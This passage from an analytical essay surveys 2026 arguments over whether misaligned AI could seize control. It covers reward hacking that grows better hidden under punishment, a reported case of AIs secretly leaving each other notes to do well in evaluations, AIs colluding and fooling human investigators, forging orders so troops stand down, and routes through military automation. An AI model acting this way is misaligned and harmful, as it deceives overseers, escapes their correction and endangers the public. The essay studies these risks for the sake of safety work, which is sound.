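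Patel doubted that anyone would give one AI control of all the robots. Shulman answered that AIs would have designed the robots' software and could have made it vulnerable from the bottom up. Even a country that built no army would have AI operating its factories. As a precedent, Patel said that Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, had given himself access to every Unix machine.

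That overstates what Thompson reported in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. He had altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so that it slipped a secret password into Unix and copied the alteration into later compilers. Anyone who read the source code would have found nothing wrong. The attack shows that one trusted tool can corrupt what people build with it, but Thompson had to deal with only a few familiar programs. Shulman's AIs would have to corrupt many different systems, in rival countries that search each other's equipment for flaws. Shulman makes this easier for them by assuming that they have already subverted every AI in the world.

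### Models that want a high score

An AI might reach the same position without having planned it. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt described how this could happen. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from a grader. Models sometimes get the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, would write programs that simply contained the answers to the tests.

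Greenblatt thinks newer models are picking up a more general tendency to seek whatever a grader would count as success. Patel brought up a more elaborate case that OpenAI had just disclosed and that its staff had taken over a month to notice. Between late May and early July, AIs inside the company had hacked a package manager (a tool for installing software) and used it to leave each other secret notes that helped them do well in evaluations.

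In Greenblatt's account, companies punish the AI cheating they catch, so the cheating that remains is better hidden. AIs also take over more of AI research. They are excellent at the parts that are easy to check, such as making training more efficient, but careless about subtler questions, such as how a new training method will affect a model's aims. They may therefore build successors that are more capable and more deceptive, while competition keeps everyone from stopping to fix the problem.

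Eventually, large teams of superhuman AIs run much of the economy, and some teams cheat together because training has rewarded them for working as a unit. An AI assigned to report misconduct may raise the alarm, but human investigators can't follow what the other AIs are doing and conclude that nothing is wrong. At some point, taking control becomes a reliable way for the AIs to get a high score and stop people from lowering it. By then, people have given them the research, the factories and the robots for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

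Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by any route by 2040 at around 35 or 40 percent. He thought the cause would probably be something odd that neither of them had mentioned.

Patel asked why an AI that wanted a high score wouldn't just break into OpenAI's servers and give itself one. Greenblatt replied that OpenAI would secure its servers and train against that hack, which might favour AIs that pursue longer-term strategies. This is one of the weaker parts of his account, because training would have to stop the AI from taking easy ways to get a high score without removing its desire for one.

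### Why punishment might teach hiding

Patel's main objection was that a model punished for cheating could learn either to hide it better or not to cheat, and he didn't see why Greenblatt expected the first. Parents punish children for breaking rules, and most children grow up with decent values. A whole generation certainly doesn't form an alliance to take everything from its parents.

Greenblatt answered that children come with social instincts, while AIs go through far more trial and error, in which they can learn very specific ways to get away with things. Patel pointed out that developers have far more power over an AI than parents do over a child, because they can copy it, tempt the copies in thousands of staged situations and adjust it directly. Greenblatt agreed, but said it was unclear how the two effects would balance. He could imagine AIs that really were well aligned by the time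 they automated research.

Whether training makes a model honest depends partly on which cheating gets caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model loses 1 point compared with honest work when monitors detect its cheating and gains 1 point when they don't. If the monitors catch a random 90 percent of all cheating, each attempt changes the model's score by an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so training pushes it towards honesty on every task. But suppose they catch all the cheating on nine tasks out of ten and none on the tenth, which is too hard for people to check. A model that cheats equally on every task still gets caught 90 percent of the time, but cheating on the hard tasks now gains 1 point every time. If the model can tell which tasks are the hard ones, it can learn to cheat only on those.

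A high detection rate is therefore not enough if the misses are predictable. Greenblatt fears they will be, because AIs will increasingly do work that people can't evaluate. He accepts, though, that the habit of honesty would carry over to some extent from easy tasks to hard ones.

The evidence so far is mixed. Patel cited Anthropic's audits, which give models chances to cheat or to copy themselves outside the company. He said misbehaviour in these audits had fallen overall, though unevenly, while reinforcement learning grew from a negligible share of training to, he guessed, nearly half. Greenblatt replied that models probably recognise most of these tests, and that the worst incidents had become more serious even as bad behaviour became rarer.

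Patel complained that this made good results count as bad news. Greenblatt conceded that he would worry more if the scores were getting worse. He suggested looking at tasks at the limit of what models can do, where he sees the most cheating. If models became reliably honest on those tasks, his account would lose much of its support.

Patel also expected smaller disasters, such as an AI killing a thousand people to raise quarterly profits, to provoke a crackdown first. Greenblatt thought companies might instead suppress the visible symptoms while the United States and China kept racing. By the end of the conversation, Patel took reward hacking more seriously but still didn't think a takeover was very likely.

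### Needing AI for protection against AI

People might also give up control knowing fairly well what they were doing, because they had no good alternative. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues this in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, software developers now need AI to find and patch flaws because other AI systems can discover so many. Auditors may come to need AI to catch AI-enabled fraud, and every country's military may come to depend on AI for protection against everyone else's. Each of these choices is sensible for whoever makes it, since refusing would leave them exposed.

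Cotra sees two dangers in this. First, if the AI systems in the American and Chinese militaries are both badly misaligned, they may cooperate against both governments even if their goals differ. Second, even if the leading company's AI does exactly what its developer wants, it might get so far ahead that rival systems no longer protect anyone from it. Cotra says we might then have to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude. The top companies are now within a few months of each other, but the same lead means much more when progress speeds up. Greenblatt's median guess is that automated research would bring four or five years of progress in one year. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth 12 to 15 months of progress at today's speed.

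The police and the armed forces would then depend on one company. Cotra thinks that if its AI obeyed the chief executive rather than the chain of command, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the US government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra is interested in two remedies. Governments could require AI companies to sell anyone the same models they use internally. They could also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. A third party would have to verify both. She is less keen on trying to keep several companies level with one another, because that is difficult to arrange and a tighter race leaves less time for safety.

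Neither remedy would slow a takeoff. Selling every internal model would spread power more widely, but it would also put the newest AI to work across the economy sooner, which a majority that wanted a slow takeoff might dislike. An AI that obeys the law protects a majority only to the extent that the majority's wishes are law.

The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes where such dependence could lead. The author imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that Congress orders the agency to give it up. DARPA could refuse, because its AI could defeat any troops the president sent. One commenter objected that the data centres would still need energy and workers from the surrounding country, and that people inside an organisation often leak or defect when their leaders seize power. The need for workers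 would shrink, though, as robots replaced them. The example also shows how coercion can return. DARPA got its AI without threatening anyone, but it can keep it only because Congress knows that force would fail.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary incentives are enough to erode human influence over the main systems society depends on, and that people could lose control without a dominant company, a sudden leap in AI or any hostile AI. For example, states have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does most of the work and the fighting, states would have less reason to listen, even though people could still vote.

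This argument is about slow change, so it can't by itself explain a takeoff that lasts months. But it could explain why a rapid takeoff that followed years of such erosion would meet little resistance. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a serious limitation here, because a majority that wants to go slowly is trying to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the outcome as inevitable, but they think preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society.

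### The argument over voluntary handover

In late 2026, people in the industry began to argue publicly about whether humans should hand over control to AI on purpose. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, opens with a conversation she had with someone who builds AI at one of the big labs. He didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could stop it from arriving. The view that humanity should entrust its future to AI has come to be called handoverism. One version comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

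Teslo can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most people's consent comes in. That seems right for a handover carried out by a few companies, so those companies could choose it voluntarily against the majority's wishes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly opposes it.

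Much of the support seems to be resignation. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told a Harvard audience people share this view because they feel the outcome is inevitable, though they don't agree it is good. In the published lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball says that constant urgent AI problems make it hard to think about where AI is heading. If he is right, people could hand over control without anyone arguing for it.

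The dispute reached the heads of the companies in November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both publicly opposed giving up human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said earlier that people would want to hand some life-critical decisions to AI. He now called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams doubts the denial, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public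 statements.

Five days after Mills's report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also described continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. Mowshowitz thinks most of the companies know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He quotes roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who thinks organisations end up bringing AI about faster and giving more of themselves to it, whatever goal they started with. If roon is right, a chief executive's statements about human control are weak evidence of what the company will do.

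Supporters of a handover also disagree about what kind of AI should be in charge. A 2026 piece from the research group Forethought argues that any handover should be to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions and act on their conclusions, even where these differ greatly from current practice. The piece raises a reasonable concern about locking in the moral beliefs of people alive today, but such an AI would be meant to overrule a majority whenever it judged the majority to be mistaken.

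### Consent by deception

A takeoff can happen without threats and still lack people's consent. A patient who agrees to surgery because the doctor forged a scan hasn't given meaningful consent. By the same standard, the AIs that wait in Greenblatt's and Shulman's stories override the majority as thoroughly as blackmailers would. They use deception rather than coercion, like the AI that forged a safety study to get the governor's signature.

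This objection is much weaker against Cotra's argument, because her buyers may know quite well what they are getting but have no better option because of other people's choices. The main complaint against an open handover is that a few people have consented on everyone's behalf.

### Late, or in reserve

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require coercion, and neither does a handover that nobody tries to reverse. In the stories about robot armies, force comes only after the industrial explosion that people had wanted to slow down. In all of these cases, the AI gets its rapid takeoff without threatening anyone, as long as the people who control the chips, permits and contracts keep granting its requests.

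If the majority starts saying no, the AI may stop waiting. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt added impatience to Shulman's reasons for an AI to act early. He imagines humans slowing progress down a lot despite the AIs' attempts to steer them, and the AIs preferring not to wait to reach the stars. A patient AI has no reason to threaten anybody unless the majority goes beyond telling pollsters it is worried and actually halts training runs and closes data centres. It is safer for people to do this while the AI is still too weak to win. Greenblatt hopes to make misaligned AIs choose, at about that stage, between continuing to do useful work and revealing themselves in an attempt that people can catch and study.

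## The case that armed forces would stop it

An AI that stopped waiting would eventually face soldiers. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer and now a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks the soldiers would win. His essay of October 30, 2026 responds to Shulman, Greenblatt and Cotra, among others. He agrees that AI agents that escape their test environments and hack companies are a serious worry, but he doubts that these incidents are leading towards a rogue AI that overthrows governments by force.

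For that to happen, he argues, an AI would have to want it, it would have to be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He describes three routes, which an AI could combine:

- It could take over weapons that armed forces already own, most likely drones and other systems that they had put under AI control.
- It could build its own weapons in automated factories, or persuade enough people to make them.
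- It could get armed forces not to fight, either by threatening or cajoling the leaders who give the orders or by controlling something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to resist.

Steckler concedes that each obstacle on these routes could be overcome. He argues that the worst outcomes are still improbable because so many unlikely things would have to go right together. The physical obstacles would also take a long time to overcome, and he expects people to grow more alert to the danger in the meantime.

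### Taking over existing weapons

The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories. It has millions of rifles and other small arms, hundreds of warships, thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and big guns, and an even larger fleet of military vehicles. People guard and operate this equipment, and most of it has no connection to the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

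Drones need people too. Someone has to switch on a small first-person-view drone, a pilot steers it through its camera, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. The AI inside them is mostly narrow software rather than a general-purpose model. So an AI trying to seize the arsenal would have to wait until the military had replaced much of its equipment with systems that are still theoretical.

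Steckler expects a long wait because armed forces are slow to replace old technology. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10, a ground-attack plane that entered service in 1975, but it was still flying A-10s in the 2020s.

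These examples show that old equipment stays in use for a long time, but new equipment can still arrive quickly alongside it. The US cavalry made its last mounted charge in January 1942, and American factories built tens of thousands of tanks during the same war. An AI with a strong enough robot force wouldn't need anyone to retire the A-10s first. The floppy disks support Steckler's case better, because nobody can reach them over the internet.

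### Building new ones

An AI that built its own weapons would run into the shortages that already hold back American manufacturers. According to Steckler's report for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. China is also on track to control the market for the older, cheaper chips that drones use in large numbers. An American company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that only two or three suppliers in the world make some of its parts. Shipbuilders also compete for engines with AI data centres, which use them in generators.

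An AI would find it very hard to secretly amass enough weapons to beat a major power. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, or more than 3 million a year, and with these it has held off one larger army without defeating it. An AI relying on similar weapons would probably need millions of them, along with launchers, batteries and people or robots to handle them, and a few hired contractors couldn't hide an operation of that size.

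However, most of the shortages are in the United States. An AI with a willing host in China would start much closer to the parts, and Shulman's scenario relies on some state playing that role. Steckler also reports an American exception. SpektreWorks, a manufacturer that may have as few as fifteen employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which it had reverse engineered from an Iranian model. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. A superintelligence could presumably do the design work faster. But SpektreWorks had $30 million to build the drone and a government that wanted it, and it is unclear how many the company can make.

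### What armed forces have automated so far

The Carnegie report groups the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds and examines which would remain in a total war with a country like China. It draws on Steckler's interviews with officials, engineers and soldiers, including people with experience in Ukraine.

| Barrier | An example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models small enough for a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
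| Military culture | From 2014 to 2025 the Army kept pairing attack helicopters with an ageing drone that units left behind when they deployed | Resistance would give way after the early stages |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds | Procedures would speed up |
| Politics | Congress has blocked the Air Force from retiring one large drone for over a decade | Opposition would be among the first barriers to fall |
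| Industry | American manufacturers rely on Chinese components | Output would rise, but some shortages would last for years |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Tests would be shorter, though commanders would still demand some reliability |
| Integration into units | During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI update | Retraining and reorganising would stay difficult |
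| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some approvals would be faster, but commanders would keep their authority |

Because Steckler wrote both works, the report isn't an independent test of his essay. Other writers broadly agree that change is slow. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that early laser-guided bombs and the Navy's first networked battle management worked long before they were widely used, although she contrasts AI with technologies that stalled like this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that moving the military's AI leadership into its research office will create new bureaucratic barriers. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, credits the Pentagon with removing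 many such barriers over 18 months. The article still expects AI use to stay limited to a few early-adopter offices unless the department builds up its policy, staff and infrastructure.

Ukraine shows what an army does when it is desperate for automation. The country has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Ukrainian companies sell $300 AI guidance modules that keep a drone flying towards a chosen target after it loses contact with its pilot. A 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Yet every Ukrainian unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back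 to the pilot so that the enemy can't jam the signal. In January 2026, the head of one Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, "overstated".

In the United States, AI has spread much faster in command and intelligence than in weapons, very few of which could fight without a crew. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps staff find and process targets. Steckler cites an official who said that older image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Nichols (2026) notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had reached 1.5 million users.

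The Iran campaign also suggests that firepower alone may not make a state give in. Steckler finds that faster targeting did not bring strategic success, and Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the war as another failure of strategic air power, even with AI's help. This makes it less likely that an AI could bomb a government into approving its factories, but it matters less if the AI only wants to deter attacks on them.

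Much less is known about China. Steckler argues that it has invested in the means of spreading new technology that the United States lacks, and that it is reportedly training soldiers to deceive enemy AI. China showed many unmanned aircraft, vehicles and submarines at a military parade in September 2025, but it hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to compare with Ukraine's. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is only a statement of intent and doesn't provide for inspections.

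### Khursheed's reply

Omar Khursheed takes the opposite view in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a LessWrong post from August 2026 that Steckler cites as a summary of the field. He argues that militaries are handing over these capabilities themselves. If so, guards and locked hangars won't protect the arsenal from an AI that turns on its owners, because the owners will have installed it on purpose.

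Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains how this could happen one layer of command at a time. Orders in an army pass down through many people, who break them into smaller orders and occasionally question or refuse one. The US Air Force is now developing drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter and obey its pilot, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. The next layer is a lead drone that receives a broad order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and directs a swarm on its own. If armies keep automating layers, one person at the top could end up commanding a force in which nobody else can refuse. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI would then need to compromise only a few points to take control of a decisive share of the force. Like Shulman, Torges expects competition between states to push armies to do this.

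Humans in the loop may not be much of a check. One officer approving 5,000 targets a day would have 17 seconds for each, even working around the clock. A larger staff could spend longer on each, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve even a thousand recommendations a day is rubber-stamping them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about people who supervise autonomous weapons, and adds that each procurement commitment makes human control harder to restore. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that tools that only recommend actions can cause misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human is formally in charge. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but leaves commanders a lot of room to decide what is appropriate.

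The safeguards are also under pressure. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent. In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), estimated global military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, and forecasters expect it to reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The 2023 figure was still less than half a percent of global military spending that year.

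Khursheed describes a trend and Steckler mostly describes the present, so a lot depends on when a superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within a year or two, as Christiano thinks it might, it will face armed forces much like today's, with crews in the planes and ships. If it arrives in fifteen years, it may face the kind of army Torges describes. Short timelines therefore favour the humans on this point, although they are usually the frightening ones in debates about AI. The advantage would shrink if the superintelligence stayed hidden and helped armies automate quickly, as the AIs do in Shulman's patient scenario.

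An army may also keep relying on people for military reasons. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that wars for survival between evenly matched states escalate until only large numbers of humans can settle them. Ukraine's demand for pilots fits this so far. The argument would no longer hold if robots became cheaper than soldiers and at least as good, which the industrial explosion is supposed to make happen.

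### Getting soldiers to stand down

An AI could force a takeoff without defeating the army if the army left its data centres and factories alone. Armies rarely attack sites in their own country without orders, so a government would first have to decide to use force. The AI could try to influence that decision or stop the army from carrying out the order.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied a similar problem, why some military coups succeed, in *Seizing Power* (2014). He compared coup attempts around the world since 1950 and interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. Singh found that a coup works more like a coordination problem than like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters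 therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They head for the radio station because a broadcast reaches everyone at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it too.

An AI that could forge or control communications would have a much better tool than a radio station. Suppose each of a hundred units will obey an order to stay in barracks only if it expects at least 60 of the others to obey. A forged order convinces 40 at first. If the units can check with one another, they learn that 60 have ignored the order, and the 40 change their minds. But if the AI controls the reports and tells every unit that 75 others have complied, the remaining 60 comply too, making the false report self-fulfilling.

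Leaders have defeated coups by the same means. When Spanish officers seized the parliament in Madrid in February 1981, King Juan Carlos telephoned regional commanders and then condemned the coup on television in uniform. During the attempt in Turkey in July 2016, President Erdoğan made a video call to a news channel, and the presenter held her phone up to the camera. An AI that can imitate faces and voices could fake such a message or tell soldiers that a real one was fake.

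False information that nobody planted has already influenced American forces. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts CNN's report that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The people involved were acting on a mistaken report that reached them through normal channels. An AI that deliberately wrote many such reports could influence an army that had not automated any weapons, a possibility that Steckler's three routes don't cover very well.

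Armies can authenticate orders with cryptographic codes, as nuclear forces do, which would make it harder for an AI to make a whole army stand down with fake orders. Torges thinks commanders have good reason to adopt such protections more widely because they preserve the commander's control. He expects more resistance to measures that limit the commander, such as requiring a second person's consent to an attack. Codes would not help if the AI deceived the real president into giving the order, since the order would then be genuine.

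Soldiers can also use channels that no AI controls. Officers can drive to the next base and talk to colleagues they know. British prime ministers write letters by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The letters are kept in a safe on board, so an AI couldn't change them remotely, but they cover only one narrow emergency. Ordinary units would need their own standing orders for when they could no longer trust electronic messages.

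Singh's finding about coup plotters also applies imperfectly to an AI. Soldiers often hold back in a coup because they don't want to kill comrades, and few would be as reluctant to destroy servers. They may also doubt that they would be safe if they sided with an AI and it won. An AI would probably do better to hide behind a human faction, making the fight look like a dispute between two groups of officers or politicians. This would create the kind of confusion that Christiano describes.

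Soldiers' doubt would help the AI if it only wanted them to do nothing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an American missile attack, suspected that the new system was wrong, and didn't report it to his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that he had one alarm to consider and time to doubt it. His scepticism prevented a war because the right response was to do nothing. A pilot who knows that AI can forge orders might be just as sceptical of a genuine order to bomb a data centre, and stay on the ground.

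On the other hand, an AI with a few large, fixed sites needs almost every squadron to stay on the ground. Coup plotters can survive a few battalions staying loyal to the government, but one or two squadrons could severely damage a data centre. If ten squadrons each had an 80 percent chance of standing down, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 11 percent. But they may watch each other before deciding, as Singh's soldiers do, in which case they could all stand down or all fly. A few squadrons would also be less of a threat once the AI had copied itself to many sites.

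### Multiplying the steps

Steckler's broadest claim is that a scenario requiring several unlikely steps is less likely than any one of them. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* makes the related complaint that these stories feel oversimplified, like films, with fewer characters and simpler plots than real history. The strength of Steckler's claim depends on how the steps relate to one another, which invented numbers can illustrate.

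The table shows four steps on the route that uses existing weapons. The last column averages two cases, weighted by an assumed 20 percent chance that armed forces will come to depend heavily on AI before a superintelligence acts and an 80 percent chance that they won't.

| Step | Heavy dependence | Light dependence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces put enough weapons under AI control | 90% | 15% | 30% |
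| The AI gets past the safeguards on them | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Nobody finds out in time | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| The remaining crewed forces lose or hold back | 70% | 20% | 30% |

Using only the averages, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 gives about 1.4 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the AI wants to seize hard power at all, the total falls to 0.7 percent, or about one in 140. Steckler's argument in its simplest form is that the total can be this low without any step being close to impossible.

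Having several routes raises an AI's overall chance of success. Suppose it has three independent routes, each with about a 1.4 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9856³, or about 4.3 percent, which halves to 2.1 percent after allowing for a 50 percent chance that the AI doesn't want to try. With twenty such routes, the total would be nearly 13 percent. No number of routes could raise it above 50 percent, because none can work unless the AI wants to use it.

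So it matters whether Steckler's three routes are three plans or three categories that cover dozens of plans. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's decision about whether to try becomes much more complicated, because it would have to weigh a small chance of winning against what it would lose if it failed.

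A common cause changes the total even more. Heavy dependence on AI makes all four steps more likely at once, so their probabilities should be multiplied within each case and then averaged across cases. With heavy dependence, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 gives about 40 percent. With light dependence, 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 gives about 0.3 percent. The weighted average is 8.3 percent, and halving it for the AI's motives leaves 4.1 percent. That is almost six times the first answer, even though the average chance of each step is the same. If the AI also has three equally good routes in each case, the total rises to about 8 percent.

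A clumsy early attempt can also alarm everyone and make later steps harder, in which case simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps overstates the danger. Steckler expects something like this when he says that the world will become more attuned to AI risk while the physical bottlenecks last. But an AI that chooses when to act doesn't have to take a chance at every step. It can wait until it controls the weapons and the safeguards have failed, and attack only when the last step looks likely to work, so long as nobody finds or replaces it first.

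The people trying to stop the AI would also have to succeed at several steps. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of noticing the danger, a 70 percent chance of agreeing on a response, a 90 percent chance of getting soldiers to carry it out, and an 80 percent chance of destroying enough of the AI's servers. Their overall chance of success would be only about 40 percent. Several countries acting separately would improve those odds, just as having several routes improves the AI's.

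In the example, about 97 percent of the danger on the single route comes from the case of heavy dependence. If the chance of heavy dependence fell from 20 percent to 5 percent, the total danger would fall from 4.1 percent to 1.1 percent. Steckler and Khursheed therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Steckler fears that talk of takeovers will lead national security officials to dismiss the whole subject. He would rather they dealt with poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which he considers a large-scale threat already, and he thinks many of the remedies would also reduce the more extreme risks. In the Carnegie report, he recommends human authority over the use of force and more testing against deliberate deception, though he also wants the United States to adopt military AI faster.

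## The case that an AI would trade rather than coerce

An AI that could defeat or deter every army might still be better off buying what it needs for a takeoff. Fighting destroys chips and power stations and kills workers that the AI could have used, and the AI might lose. Bales suggested this when he compared AIs to nations that trade because war would leave them worse off. Whether he is right depends heavily on how patient the AI is and what people can still refuse to give it.

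### Trading or stealing

The economist Henry Thompson models the choice as a short game in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). A superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example with fines or a cap on its electricity. The AI would most like to steal and go unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

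| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 2 | 5 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −10 | −3 |

The AI will trade when people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. If the AI steals the zinc, people lose 8 by doing nothing and only 3 by punishing it, so they will punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc, because buying gives it 2 and being punished gives it −10. But if the AI also runs the power grid, punishing it could cause blackouts that raise people's loss from 3 to 12. They would then rather lose the zinc, so the AI steals it.

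The AI may be unsure whether people will punish theft. If it expects punishment with probability q, stealing is worth 10 − 20q on average, which is less than the 2 it gets from trading when q is above 40 percent. So even a fairly unreliable government could deter the AI from stealing. Small thefts would be harder to deter. If people lose 3 by punishing the AI, they gain nothing by punishing a theft in which they lose 2, and Thompson accepts that they may let some thefts go, as societies already tolerate some crime. An AI could take a great deal through many small thefts unless people were willing to punish them at a loss to discourage later ones.

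### When people can't punish the AI

Thompson then weakens humanity's position in stages. In the next version, the AI is too strong for people to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their zinc production there. The game now repeats indefinitely, and the AI can also skim, taking little enough that people stay.

Suppose that stealing everything brings the AI 10 in the first round and 4 in each later round, because people have fled, while skimming brings 7 every round. The choice depends on the AI's discount factor δ, the value today of one unit in the next round, which lies between 0 and 1. Stealing is worth 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ) and skimming 7/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when δ(10 − 4) ≥ 10 − 7, which means δ must be at least 0.5. An AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 70 from skimming and 46 from stealing. It never trades, because Thompson assumes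 that robbing even a depleted population yields more than buying at the market price.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so people have only one AI to deal with. The same inequality applies, but now the AI refrains from taking everything because people who lose everything have little reason to produce the following year. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about autocrats, who have a stake in their subjects' output once nobody else can rob them. The AI might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more.

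In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People move first, and because the AI would steal a large surplus, they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then get more zinc only by paying in advance. If the zinc is worth 6 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 3, it pays as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than half. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

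I find this version the least convincing.

The argument requires people everywhere to hold back their output together, since one full warehouse is enough to tempt the AI. It also reverses the earlier assumption that the AI would gain more by robbing people who had cut production than by trading with them. It now assumes that the AI would gain less by robbing them than by leaving them alone.

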